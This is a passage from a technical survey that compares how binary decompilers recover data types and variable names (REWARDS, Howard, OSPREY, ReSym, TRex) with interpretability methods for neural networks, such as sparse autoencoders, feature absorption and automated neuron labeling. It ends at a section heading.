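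Lin and colleagues tested REWARDS on 10 Linux utilities, including `ls`, `ping` and `ps`. Of the data structures the programs used, it correctly identified an average of 97% on the stack, 100% on the heap and over 85% among global variables. Some errors occurred because the code accessed each field of a struct directly, without first computing the struct's address, so nothing showed that the fields belonged together. Others occurred because the compiler put variables from different branches in the same stack slot. The analysis was also thousands of times slower than running the programs normally.

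### Howard: inferring layout from access patterns

REWARDS can't type a value that isn't connected to an anchor. A year later, Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos pointed out in *Howard* that this excludes most of a program's internal data structures. Their tool of the same name needs no anchors and instead tracks how the program computes each address. Like TRex, it groups locations that the program reaches from the same base address, and like DIVINE, it treats evenly spaced accesses as a sign of an array.

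Routine operations can hide these patterns. The library function `memset`, which fills memory with a single value, may write to a struct four bytes at a time, as if it were an array of integers. Howard therefore compares all the ways the program accesses the same memory and picks the least generic one. If one loop moves in 4-byte steps and another in 12-byte steps, Howard uses the 12-byte steps, because 4 bytes is just the machine's word size.

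Slowinska and colleagues tested Howard on five programs with anchors turned off. To run as much of the code as possible, they used existing test suites and KLEE, a tool that searches for inputs that reach new parts of a program.

| Program | Functions that ran | Variables used |
|---|---|---|
| `wget` | 51% | 56% |
| `fortune` | 71% | 77% |
| `grep` | 50% | 56% |
| `gzip` | 70% | 81% |
| `lighttpd` | 55% | 62% |

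Slowinska and colleagues concluded that Howard correctly identified practically all the memory that programs used. They published the accuracy figures only as charts, but *DDE* (Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos, 2010) gave numbers for an earlier version tested on `fortune`. On the stack, that version got 83% of variables right and for 6% listed the fields of a struct as separate variables, while another 9% were unused. On the heap, it got 90% of the memory right and missed the nesting of structs in another 9%.

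Howard also misclassified some structs as arrays because `memset` accessed them like arrays and no other access ruled this out. It misses very short arrays because it only recognizes an array when a loop accesses at least four elements.

### LOHRE: testing a language model's guesses

Laika, REWARDS and Howard passively observe a program's behavior, whereas *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs experiments. A language model reads a decompiled function and proposes a layout for each struct. LOHRE then picks the most uncertain field and runs the function in an emulator on two inputs that differ only in that field.

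In one example, a function looks up an item in a hash table. The table's struct has an eight-byte field that could be either a pointer to another struct or a 64-bit number. The function reads the second struct and finishes normally when the test input has a pointer in that field, but crashes when it has a number, because it tries to use the number as an address. This suggests that the field is a pointer.

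LOHRE summarizes each run $r$ by its depth:

$$d(r) = \text{number of distinct code blocks executed} + \text{number of external calls}$$

A wrong type often makes the function stop early, which reduces the depth. But in 9.7% of tests with an incorrect alternative type, the depth increased because the function entered a long error-handling routine. LOHRE therefore also gives the language model a short summary of how the function used the field. It stores its findings about each struct for reuse when it analyzes other functions.

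Jiang and colleagues tested LOHRE on RealType, a benchmark of compiled programs with known types, and on 4,280 functions from Windows system files. They measured how often it recovered a struct's complete layout, including its field types, and repeated the tests with parts of LOHRE removed.

| Version | RealType | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.9% | 35.6% |
| Without running the code | 19.3% | 9.2% |
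| Without sharing findings between functions | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| With full execution records instead of summaries | 30.3% | 14.3% |

Running the code about tripled the score on RealType and nearly quadrupled it on the Windows functions. Most of this gain disappeared when the language model was given full execution records, so the improvement also depended on how LOHRE selected the evidence. The complete system took an average of 401 seconds per function.

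### Code that never runs leaves no evidence

The high scores for REWARDS and Howard cover only the parts of a program that ran. The tests of `wget` used 1,620 of its 2,905 variables. Even a perfect method could not have recovered anything about the other 44% from those runs.

Data can also go unused in code that does run. In the REWARDS example, "hello world" takes 12 bytes, including the zero that marks its end. REWARDS therefore reports a 12-byte text array followed by four unused bytes, although the source declares 16 bytes of text. A shorter message would have produced a shorter array. Lin and colleagues score the 12-byte result as correct.

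LOHRE can run a function that no ordinary test would reach, but emulation failed in 16.2% of RealType cases, sometimes because libraries were missing. If a function never touches a field in the middle of a struct, the accesses around that field may reveal a gap but not what the gap contains. Unused fields at the end of the struct may leave no sign that they exist.

Static methods such as VSA don't have this problem, since they also analyze branches that rarely run. But they have to estimate which addresses an instruction might use, whereas a dynamic method records the actual ones.

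### How SAEs go wrong

SAEs are also trained on a sample of runs, though often a very large one, such as Bricken and colleagues' 8 billion activation vectors. More data will help if a feature was missing from the sample, but some errors persist because the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one.

Feature splitting, which affected the transcoders in the comparison with VPD, also occurs in SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent a word's first letter, a property that is easy to check. In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on a letter's best latent, then added latents one at a time and counted a split if an added latent clearly improved the classifier. Feature splitting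 resembles Laika's separate classes for leaves and internal nodes, but it is often harmless because either version may be useful.

Absorption, a worse problem, occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its feature because a more specific latent activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues examined one latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

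To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers removed the "short" latent. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. Anyone who relied on the first latent to find words that start with S would therefore miss "short", although the model encodes its first letter.

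Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for two other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it ignores cases where the general latent is active but too weak. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE designed to learn hierarchies of features, still uses the first-letter test.

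### Why the sparsity penalty favors absorption

A made-up example shows why training leads to absorption. Suppose a parent feature has the direction (1, 0) and its child has (0, 1). The child is active only when the parent is, and this happens half the time. The activations are then (1, 0) when only the parent is active and (1, 1) when both are.

The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. The merged dictionary has one latent for "parent without child" and another, with the direction (0.71, 0.71), for "parent and child". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

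| Input | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 |

A penalty on the number of active latents therefore favors the merged dictionary, as does the older penalty on the sum of their strengths. With the true dictionary, that sum is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second, an average of 1.5. With the merged one, the sums are 1 and √2, an average of about 1.21. More samples of the same kind would not change either result.

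Different samples might separate the features. If the child sometimes appeared without the parent, the activation would be (0, 1). The merged dictionary could reconstruct it only by giving the parent latent a negative strength, which ReLU doesn't allow. With only two latents, training would then favor keeping the features separate, although a larger SAE could add a third latent instead.

Chanin and colleagues showed this dependence on the data in a toy experiment with four features and four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made the second feature appear only with the first, still on 5% of inputs. The first latent stopped activating when both features were present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two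 latents were unaffected.

The features and their directions were the same in both runs, so the change in the dictionary came entirely from the data. Laika has a similar weakness, because a program can produce different data structures when it runs on different inputs. The toy experiment suggests that an SAE trained only on computer code, for example, could merge features that ordinary prose would keep separate, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model. No choice of text would help with "short" and "starts with S", because the word "short" always starts with S.

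### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but leads to another error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, each latent tends to mix in parts of related features. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

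For example, suppose the SAE has only one latent and no biases, and is trained on the same two activations. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, (1, 0), it reconstructs the first activation perfectly but misses the child in the second, so the average squared error is 0.5. Turning the latent to about (0.85, 0.53) lowers the average error to 0.19. Training will therefore move the latent to this mixed direction, which matches neither feature.

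Chanin and colleagues think SAEs for language models almost certainly have correlated features and too few latents. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Since widening an SAE increases absorption but reduces hedging, researchers can't expect to avoid both just by choosing the right dictionary size.

### Could SAE researchers measure coverage?

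Howard's results include counts of the functions and variables the tests reached. Similar counts for an SAE would help readers judge what its training data could have revealed, but this is only an inference from the comparison.

The usual measure of coverage would not work because an ordinary transformer uses nearly all its weights on every input, so almost any text would score close to 100%. A better measure might count how often each neuron or parameter component has a noticeable effect on the output. Researchers could also compare the SAE's reconstruction error across kinds of text, such as legal documents, code and chat. A much higher error on one kind would suggest that the training sample had too little of it.

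The toy experiment suggests also recording combinations of latents. For each related pair, researchers could count how often each latent was active without the other. If one was never active alone, the data could not show whether the two were separate features. When ordinary text contains no such example, researchers could borrow LOHRE's approach and change the activation directly, adding one direction without the other and observing how later layers respond. That response could be misleading, though, because such an activation might never occur naturally.

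None of these measures would give a true percentage, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Slowinska and colleagues could divide by the total number of variables because they had the debug information.

### Could tokens serve as anchors?

A network's input and output tokens are the nearest equivalent of system calls, because researchers know exactly what each one is. Researchers could label early latents by the input tokens that activate them and late latents by the output tokens they promote, then pass these labels through the layers in between. D-RASP's token variables, developed independently, resemble the first half of this idea and worked in small transformers.

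In a larger model, the labels would probably become less reliable with distance. A process ID is still a process ID after a program copies it to another address, but a transformer layer usually mixes many directions together, so a label that fits the layer's input may fit its output only partly. Slowinska and colleagues' objection to REWARDS would also apply, since latents in the middle layers may have no simple connection to any single token.

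A token is also weaker evidence of a value's role than a system call is. The call in the REWARDS example returns only a process ID, but the token "short" has a meaning, a spelling and a part of speech. An anchor would correctly connect Chanin and colleagues' second latent to the word "short", but it wouldn't show that the latent also gives the model the information that the word starts with S. Token anchors could therefore provide a first label for some latents, but researchers would still need to test what later layers use those latents for.

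## Learned and probabilistic recovery of types and names

A rule can assign a type only if the program uses the value in a way that reveals the type, and many variables have few such uses. If a program sets a number to zero, copies it once and never uses it again, no instruction shows whether the number is signed. *OSPREY* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes a struct in the Unix program `sha256sum` that one function keeps on its own stack and never shares. The paper's tool misses the struct because it finds no useful hints. Other variables have plenty of hints, but the hints contradict each other.

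Statistical methods can help recover both types and names. Probabilistic methods combine hints that are individually too weak or inconsistent to settle a type. Learned methods fill gaps with what programmers usually write, which they learn from thousands of programs with available source code.

### How OSPREY combines weak hints

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified function from the compression program `gzip`. In C-like notation, it does this:

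```
v = {x: 0, y: 1}             a struct of two eight-byte integers, on the stack
if (...)  p = &v
else      p = malloc(16), then copy v to *p
output(p->x, p->y)
```

The compiler copies the whole struct at once, using a pair of 16-byte instructions that are often used for floating-point numbers. As a result, IDA wrongly typed `v` as a union of an array and a single 16-byte value. Ghidra typed `v` as two unrelated integers and `p` as a pointer to an array of four smaller integers.

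OSPREY finds three hints that `v` and the heap block have the same type:

- The program copies one directly to the other.
- The pointer `p` can hold the address of either.
- One instruction reads `x` from both, and another reads `y` from both.

Any of these could happen by chance. OSPREY therefore turns each hint into a constraint with a weight, typically 0.8 if the hint supports a claim and 0.2 if it counts against it. In a simplified calculation that starts from even odds and treats the hints as independent, $a$ hints in favor and $b$ against give

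$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{a} \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{b} = 4^{\,a-b}$$

A single hint in favor gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Three in favor and one against give 16 to 1, or 94%, so the contradictory hint lowers the probability without deciding the outcome. A rule-based tool would have to choose one type or, like IDA, print a union.

The calculation overstates the evidence for this function, because the last two hints both follow from the fact that `p` can hold either address. OSPREY itself links all its claims about a program in one graph. If two blocks of memory probably have the same type, a field in one is evidence for a field at the same offset in the other. Even a small program produces about 3,000 linked claims, so OSPREY first solves them in groups of about 40, one region of memory at a time. For the `gzip` function, it gives a probability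 of 0.7 that `v` is a struct and 0.3 that it is two separate integers.

OSPREY collects hints by following a sample of paths through the code, without real inputs. It adjusts the odds at each branch because even odds would favor short paths. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, a program has three possible paths, and a coin toss at each branch would pick the shortest half the time. OSPREY makes all three equally likely. It doesn't check whether any input could make the program follow a given path, so some of the hints are false.

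On 101 coreutils programs compiled without optimization, OSPREY had a precision of 90% (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 89% (the share of real variables it recovered correctly). Ghidra scored 70% and 77%. The difference was larger for structs, arrays, unions and pointers to structs or unions, where OSPREY's recall was 74% and neither Ghidra nor IDA reached 28%. These figures cover only functions that the path sampling reached. They may also reflect lenient scoring. Bosamiya and colleagues, who obtained some of OSPREY's output, inferred that the scoring counted any four-byte basic type as correct, whether the source declared an integer or a floating-point number.

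Compiler optimization removes some of the hints OSPREY uses. OSPREY recognizes an array partly because one instruction in a loop accesses all its elements. The compiler may replace that instruction with several copies that each access different elements. At the highest optimization level, OSPREY's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on coreutils.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand. On five other programs, varying the supporting weight from 0.7 to 0.9 and the opposing weight from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the F1 score by less than 2%. The number of hints seems to matter more than their exact weights. But because the weights are set by hand, a result of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such answers are right.

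### Models trained on compiled source code

Learned methods train a model to predict the original names and types, using examples from open-source projects compiled with debug information. The main designs differ in which part of the program the model takes as input.

DIRTY (2022) is a transformer, trained on C projects from GitHub, that takes a decompiler's output as text and suggests a name and a type for each variable. The text contains clues that type rules don't use. For example, a variable that receives the result of `strlen` and then sets the limit of a loop is probably called `len`. Bosamiya and colleagues point out that DIRTY can only choose from the 48,888 types in its training data, so it can't describe a struct that isn't among them.

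**StateFormer** (2021) learns how instructions behave before it learns about types. In the first stage, which needs no type labels, the model learns to predict instructions' output values from their input values, and the reverse. The second stage trains it to assign one of 35 types. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) classes StateFormer as a dynamic method because it learns from program states. Bosamiya and colleagues think this approach could be especially useful for new processors, for which nobody has yet written rules.

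**TYGR** (2024) and **ByteTR** (2025) apply graph neural networks to graphs of how data moves through a program. In these networks, each node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbors' vectors. TYGR builds one graph per function and handles only variables stored on the stack. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Edge of Function*, found that nearly half of all variables pass between functions, and that optimization moves many of them from the stack to registers. They therefore designed ByteTR to follow a variable from function to function, wherever it is stored. Because rare types would have had too few examples, they replaced custom types with basic ones. For example, ByteTR reports a `FILE *` as a pointer to a struct.

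*ReSym* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines logical rules with two trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model. One copy predicts the names and types of local variables, and the other interprets expressions that read a field of a struct, such as `*(int *)(a1 + 28)`. Each model processes one function at a time, but a single function rarely uses every field. ReSym therefore uses the rules to group variables that probably have the same type, such as a variable that one function passes to another and the parameter that receives it. It makes an exception for functions like `memset`, which accept any kind of data, because two variables passed to them may have different types.

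The predictions for a group may disagree, so ReSym takes a vote. In one example, four functions produced the names `bufferSize`, `mySize`, `mySize` and `buffer` for the same field. A simple majority would choose `mySize`. ReSym instead splits each name into words and adds up its similarity to the other three:

$$\text{similarity}(n, n') = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in } n + \text{words in } n'}$$

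`bufferSize` wins with a score of 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.67, compared with 1.5 for `mySize` and 0.67 for `buffer`, although the programmer had called the field `size`. Voting selects the name that best represents the predictions, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

**XTRIDE** (2026) uses a much older technique based on n-grams, which are short runs of neighboring tokens. It counts how often each variable type appeared in a given pattern in the training code. If the variable in `fclose(_)` was nearly always a `FILE *`, XTRIDE predicts that type when the same pattern appears again. Looking up counts is much faster than running a large neural network. XTRIDE also gives its predictions confidence scores, so a user can ignore those with low scores.

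### What the published scores measure

| System | Test programs | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSPREY | 101 coreutils programs, unoptimized | matching structure, without names | 90% precision, 89% recall |
| ReSym | functions from GitHub projects not used in training | exact source type | 64.6% of variables |
| ByteTR | TYDA, a collection covering four processor architectures and four optimization levels | correct basic type | 75.84% average precision |

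These numbers don't show which system is best. ByteTR gets full credit for "pointer to a struct", while ReSym has to name the struct.

Comparisons on the same data are more informative, though the researchers were testing their own systems. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, ReSym got 60.7% of types right and DIRTY 55.8%. Li and colleagues reported that on TYDA, ByteTR outperformed StateFormer by about 12%, TYGR by 23% and DIRTY by 33%.

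ReSym got 89.5% of types and 88.2% of names right on functions that also appeared in its training data, but only 49.9% and 37.5% on the rest. The repeated functions were mostly shared library code. For structs, the offset and size were right for 72.9% of the fields ReSym reported, but it found only 28.9% of all fields. One reason it found so few is that its data-flow analysis misses some connections, which leaves variables of the same type in separate groups.

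### Renaming the variables in identical code

A model that reads decompiled text also reads the variable names in it. The decompiler invents names such as `a1` and `v3`, and analysts often replace them with temporary names as they work. Renaming a variable doesn't change what the code does, so it shouldn't change the types either.

Bosamiya and colleagues tested this on ReSym with the linked-list function they had used to test TRex. For each order of the struct's two fields, they made 100 versions of the function with randomly chosen variable names.

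| ReSym's answer | Pointer first | Integer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct struct | 32% | 2% |
| Valid C type, but wrong | 38% | 36% |
| No sensible C type | 30% | 62% |

The answers in the last row included structs that seemed to contain themselves, with no pointer. ReSym takes field offsets as input, and the researchers supplied the correct ones, so it couldn't get them wrong. TRex got the struct right for both field orders, and renaming can't affect it because it doesn't use names.

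The test covered one small function. ReSym was trained on code that used the decompiler's own names, so random words were unfamiliar to it. Bosamiya and colleagues also had to write about 500 lines of code to replace a part of ReSym that its developers couldn't share. Even so, the results show that a single correct answer from ReSym is weak evidence that it inferred the type from the code's behavior.

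TRex and ReSym were much closer with the decompiler's original names. Bosamiya and colleagues scored each predicted type higher the more closely it matched the source. ReSym at first scored below a baseline that reported only each variable's size, mainly because many of ReSym's answers could not be matched to memory locations. When the researchers used the baseline's answer for every variable without an answer, TRex averaged 3.82 and ReSym 3.68 on coreutils. ReSym was slightly ahead on a second set of programs, at 3.99 to 3.95.

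Bosamiya and colleagues concluded that neither approach is strictly better. They suggested combining them, using a system like TRex to recover the structure and a learned model to propose readable names. Their main concern about learned models is that reverse engineers often study code unlike anything in the training data. Malware is an extreme case because its writers have a reason to make it unusual.

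### A decompiler trained on compiled transformers

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) also applies the learned approach to neural networks. Thurnherr and Riesen generated many RASP programs, used the Tracr compiler to turn each one into transformer weights, and trained a model to produce the source program from the weights.

The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the originals.

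This directly tests a decompiler method on neural networks, but only on networks built by a compiler. Tracr normally gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Trained networks lack this layout. A model that learned Tracr's conventions would have the same problem as ReSym with unfamiliar names, and the problem would probably be worse.

Huang and colleagues' D-RASP method works on some small transformers trained in the usual way, but it doesn't learn from pairs of networks and programs. Its success therefore doesn't show that a decompiler trained on Tracr's output would work on those transformers.

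### Labeling latents with language models

For larger networks, the closest equivalent of predicting variable names is automated labeling, which developed independently of decompiler research. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues set out the basic method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 received only the explanation and new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the neuron's real activations.

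Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Bricken and colleagues later applied a similar method to SAE latents and found that explanations of the latents predicted activations better than explanations of neurons did.

A variable name such as `len` describes what the program uses a number for, while a label of this kind describes what makes a latent respond. The two "French" latents in the earlier example could therefore both get high scores for the same label, even though they do different jobs.

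*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly. Even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong about when the neuron was active. The paper also found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations described.

### Nobody has an answer key for trained networks

The learned decompiler methods all depend on correct answers that are easy to obtain. Xie and colleagues compiled 7,416 projects into 113,696 binaries, and Li and colleagues used a dataset with over 105 million variables. Researchers can get more examples by compiling more source code or compiling the same code with different settings.

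Nothing similar exists for trained networks. Researchers can save a network's activations on billions of tokens, but no record says which features those activations represent. The available substitutes all have drawbacks:

- **Compiled networks** come with exact answers but are much tidier than trained ones.
- **Toy models** go through real training, but researchers know only which features they put in the data, and the network may compute with them in an unexpected way.
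- **Labels from a language model** are available for any network, but a model trained on them would learn to repeat the labeler's mistakes.

StateFormer suggests a way to use unlabeled data. Its first stage needs only instructions and their input and output values. Researchers could similarly train a model to predict how a network's components transform activations, using as many networks and inputs as they like. This is only an inference from the comparison, and the second stage would still lack labels. Such a model might accurately predict what a component does but be unable to describe it in words.

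OSPREY needs no labeled examples, so its approach may be easier to carry over. Suppose researchers want to know whether two latents in neighboring layers represent the same feature. The latents may be active on the same tokens, have similar directions and affect the same later components. None of these hints proves a match, but OSPREY's method could combine them. The hints would often overlap, as two of OSPREY's did in the `gzip` function, and the amount of overlap would be hard to determine. Zhang and colleagues could check their results against debug information and confirm that the exact weights made little difference. Interpretability researchers would have to rely on a weaker check, such as whether treating the latents as one helps predict the effect of removing them.

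### Confidence scores, abstention and harmless changes

A confidence score is useful only if it predicts accuracy. Researchers can test a decompiler's scores by checking whether about 90% of the predictions scored near 0.9 match the debug information. They can then choose a threshold and have the tool abstain below it, for example by printing a variable's size without guessing its type.

Explanation scores are already a parallel in automated labeling, and they let researchers discard weak labels. Researchers could also test whether a label's score on one set of text predicts its accuracy on another, without knowing the network's true features. But this would test only how well the label predicts activations. The stricter tests of GPT-4's explanations showed that a high score doesn't guarantee that the label describes what the network uses the neuron for.

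Low confidence can also show where more evidence would help. Jiang and colleagues' LOHRE, for example, uses its test runs on the field with the lowest confidence. A labeling tool could similarly run ablations on latents with several plausible labels, though this is untested.

Tests like the renaming experiment may transfer best because they don't require knowing the correct answer. Several changes to a network leave its behavior exactly the same. Researchers can swap two neurons in an MLP layer along with all their weights or, if the layer uses ReLU, double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights. A tool that reads weights should describe the same computation before and after either change. Applying such changes to Tracr's networks would show whether a decompiler trained on those networks relies on accidental features of the compiler's layout.

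Labeling tools need a different version of the test. Researchers could shuffle the example passages, renumber the latents or multiply all the displayed activations by a constant, then check whether the label keeps its meaning. If the tool reads labels people have given other latents, researchers could replace those labels with neutral placeholders. Bosamiya and colleagues found that ReSym performs better when an analyst has already supplied good names, so misleading names could presumably make it perform worse. A labeling tool that builds on earlier labels could similarly spread a mistake to new ones.

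Passing these tests doesn't make a label correct. A tool that labeled every latent "text" would pass them all.

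## Why the original variables and types cannot be recovered uniquely

Decompiler researchers check the variables and types they recover against debug information, but the binary alone doesn't contain enough information to recover all of them. If two source programs with different types compile to the same machine code, a tool that sees only the machine code has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Bosamiya and colleagues designed TRex around this problem.

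### Different sources, identical machine code

Bosamiya and colleagues wrote four pairs of small C functions and compiled them with optimization turned on. The two functions in each pair compiled to identical machine code.

| What the machine code hides | One source | The other source |
|---|---|---|
| Size | flips every bit of an 8-bit number | flips every bit of a 32-bit number |
| Pointer or integer | returns the address of character `i` in a text | adds two 64-bit integers |
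| Struct or separate variables | stores `x` in two local variables and adds them | stores `x` in two fields of a local struct and adds them |
| Loop or multiplication | copies `n` to `r`, then adds 1 to `r`, `n` times | multiplies `n` by 2 |

In either version of the size example, the processor can flip all 32 bits, because a caller that uses only 8 bits ignores the rest. A character takes up one byte, so the program finds the address of character `i` by adding `i` to the starting address, as in ordinary addition. Two local integers can end up next to each other on the stack whether or not the programmer put them in a struct. In the last pair, the compiler works out what the loop will produce and leaves the loop out. This pair shows the loss of a loop and the variable `r`, but not of a parameter's type, because both functions take and return the same type.

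### Context, likely answers and average accuracy

These functions are tiny, and the rest of the program might contain more evidence. If a caller uses the result of the addition as a memory address, that result is a pointer. If every caller of the bit-flipping function uses only the lowest byte, the 8-bit version is more likely. Callers provide no evidence about the other two pairs, because they have no access to the local variables and both versions in each pair return the same results.

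Bosamiya and colleagues accept that context can settle some cases, but point out that someone could construct similar pairs of whole programs, so no tool could be perfect however much code it saw. More context still reduces the number of possible sources.

A tool can also choose the most likely source. Suppose that 100 functions compile to the same addition, and that 80 of them add integers while 20 find a character's address. A tool that always answers "integer" is right 80 times. If $P(t, b)$ is the share of functions that have source types $t$ and machine code $b$, the highest average accuracy that any tool could reach is

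$$\sum_b \max_t P(t, b)$$

For each piece of machine code, the best possible tool picks the most common source types and gets the others wrong. A single pair of source programs with different types but the same machine code proves that this tool's accuracy is below 100%, but it could still be 99.9%. Bosamiya and colleagues say their pairs reflect common patterns in source code. They did not measure how common these patterns are, so their argument doesn't show how far current tools are from the best possible accuracy.

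Their own results suggest that knowing what programmers usually write does help. When only exact matches with the source types counted, the learned system ReSym had a precision of 42% on coreutils, compared with 21% for TRex. On the second set of programs, ReSym's precision was 29% and TRex's was 25%. ReSym's recall was far lower, at about 20% on both sets, compared with over 90% for TRex. An analyst also needs to know when the likely answer is wrong, and ReSym's changing answers in the renaming test show that this can be hard to tell.

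### Reconstruction instead of recovery

Bosamiya and colleagues designed TRex's structural types for type reconstruction, which uses deduction to find the nearest source-level types that fit the code's observed behavior. They propose this as an alternative to type recovery, which uses deduction to look for the types in the original source.

Bosamiya and colleagues argue that reverse engineers need to know what a program does with a value and how to write other code that works with it. A type can help with both even if it looks nothing like the original. They also suspect that trying to recover source types has led researchers to build complicated tools that fit the habits of particular compilers.

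The new goal requires a new definition of correctness, because several answers can now be acceptable. A type that fits the observed behavior may also be too narrow for other uses. For example, if a function receives a pointer to a struct of two integers and accesses only the first, a pointer to one integer is consistent with everything the function does. An analyst who relied on that type to create a new struct would reserve too little memory.

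### Rewriting activations in another basis

A neural network's activations can also take different forms without any change in behavior. Let the row vector $h$ be an activation, and let $W$ be a weight matrix that reads it. Let $Q$ be a rotation, which means that multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity matrix, $QQ^\top = I$. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives a short form of the argument:

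$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = h(QQ^\top)W = hW$$

For example, take

$$h = (1, 2), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. After the rotation, the activation is (−1, 2) and the weights are (1, 3), so the output is −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5. The output is the same because we rotated the weights along with the activation.

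In a transformer, the layers that write to the residual stream have to change too. If a layer adds $aV$ to the stream, replacing $V$ with $VQ$ keeps the whole sum rotated:

$$hQ + aVQ = (h + aV)Q$$

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all use the same rotation for the model's outputs to stay exactly the same.

Normalization, which got in the way of D-RASP, interferes little with rotation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. Layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which treats one direction differently from the rest. *SliceGPT* (2024) avoids this by moving the subtraction into neighboring weight matrices. It then rotates the stream so that it can shrink the model by deleting the least important coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024)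 uses rotations to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

There is much less freedom to change coordinates inside an MLP layer than in the residual stream, because the MLP layer has a privileged basis. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which disguises a model's activations to protect users' data, rotates the residual stream but only reorders the MLP neurons.

If a model represents "French" along some direction, the rotated model represents it along the rotated direction. The angles between features stay the same, so the freedom to rotate the stream doesn't make its features arbitrary. The harder problem is that a single set of activations can have many decompositions.

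### What sparsity adds

Suppose that a dictionary $D$ and latents $z$ rebuild an activation exactly, so that $x = Dz$. For any invertible matrix $R$, another dictionary does equally well:

$$x = Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z)$$

Infinitely many dictionaries give equally good reconstructions, but sparsity excludes most of them, because when $z$ has only one active latent, $R^{-1}z$ usually has many. The only matrices that keep every sparse $z$ equally sparse are those that reorder or rescale the latents, which doesn't change what the latents mean.

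A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its latents. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that this can hold even when there are more latents than dimensions. The proof assumes that a true dictionary generated the data with at most $k$ active latents at a time, and that this dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which means that two different sets of latent strengths, each with at most $k$ active latents, never produce the same activation. The data must also include enough different combinations of latents. Under these conditions, any dictionary that rebuilds all the data with at most $k$ active latents at a time must match the true one, apart from order and scale.

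The proof is short for $k = 1$. Suppose the data contain each true direction $a_i$ once, and a rival dictionary also explains each of them with one latent. Every true direction is then a multiple of some rival direction:

$$a_i = c_i\, b_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the index of the rival latent that explains $a_i$. If the same rival latent explained two true directions, they would be multiples of each other. The true dictionary could then describe one activation in two ways, which the spark condition forbids. Each true direction must therefore have its own rival latent.

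With $k$ active latents, any $2k$ directions in the dictionary must be linearly independent, so the condition gets stricter as $k$ grows. The two-dimensional example from the introduction to SAEs, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), meets the condition for one active latent but not for two. The activation (0.4, −0.8) is both the sum of (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8) and 0.4 times (1, 0) minus 0.8 times (0, 1). A ReLU would rule out the negative strength, but Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows negative values. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so researchers usually have to rely on substitutes that are easier to check.

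The amount of data needed is another obstacle. If the strengths are random, the theorem guarantees recovery from $k + 1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ latents. For 16 latents with three active, there are 560 combinations, so four examples of each, or 2,240 in total, are enough. An SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active has more than $10^{180}$ combinations, and no dataset could include them all. Fewer examples might be enough in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

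### Testing the conditions

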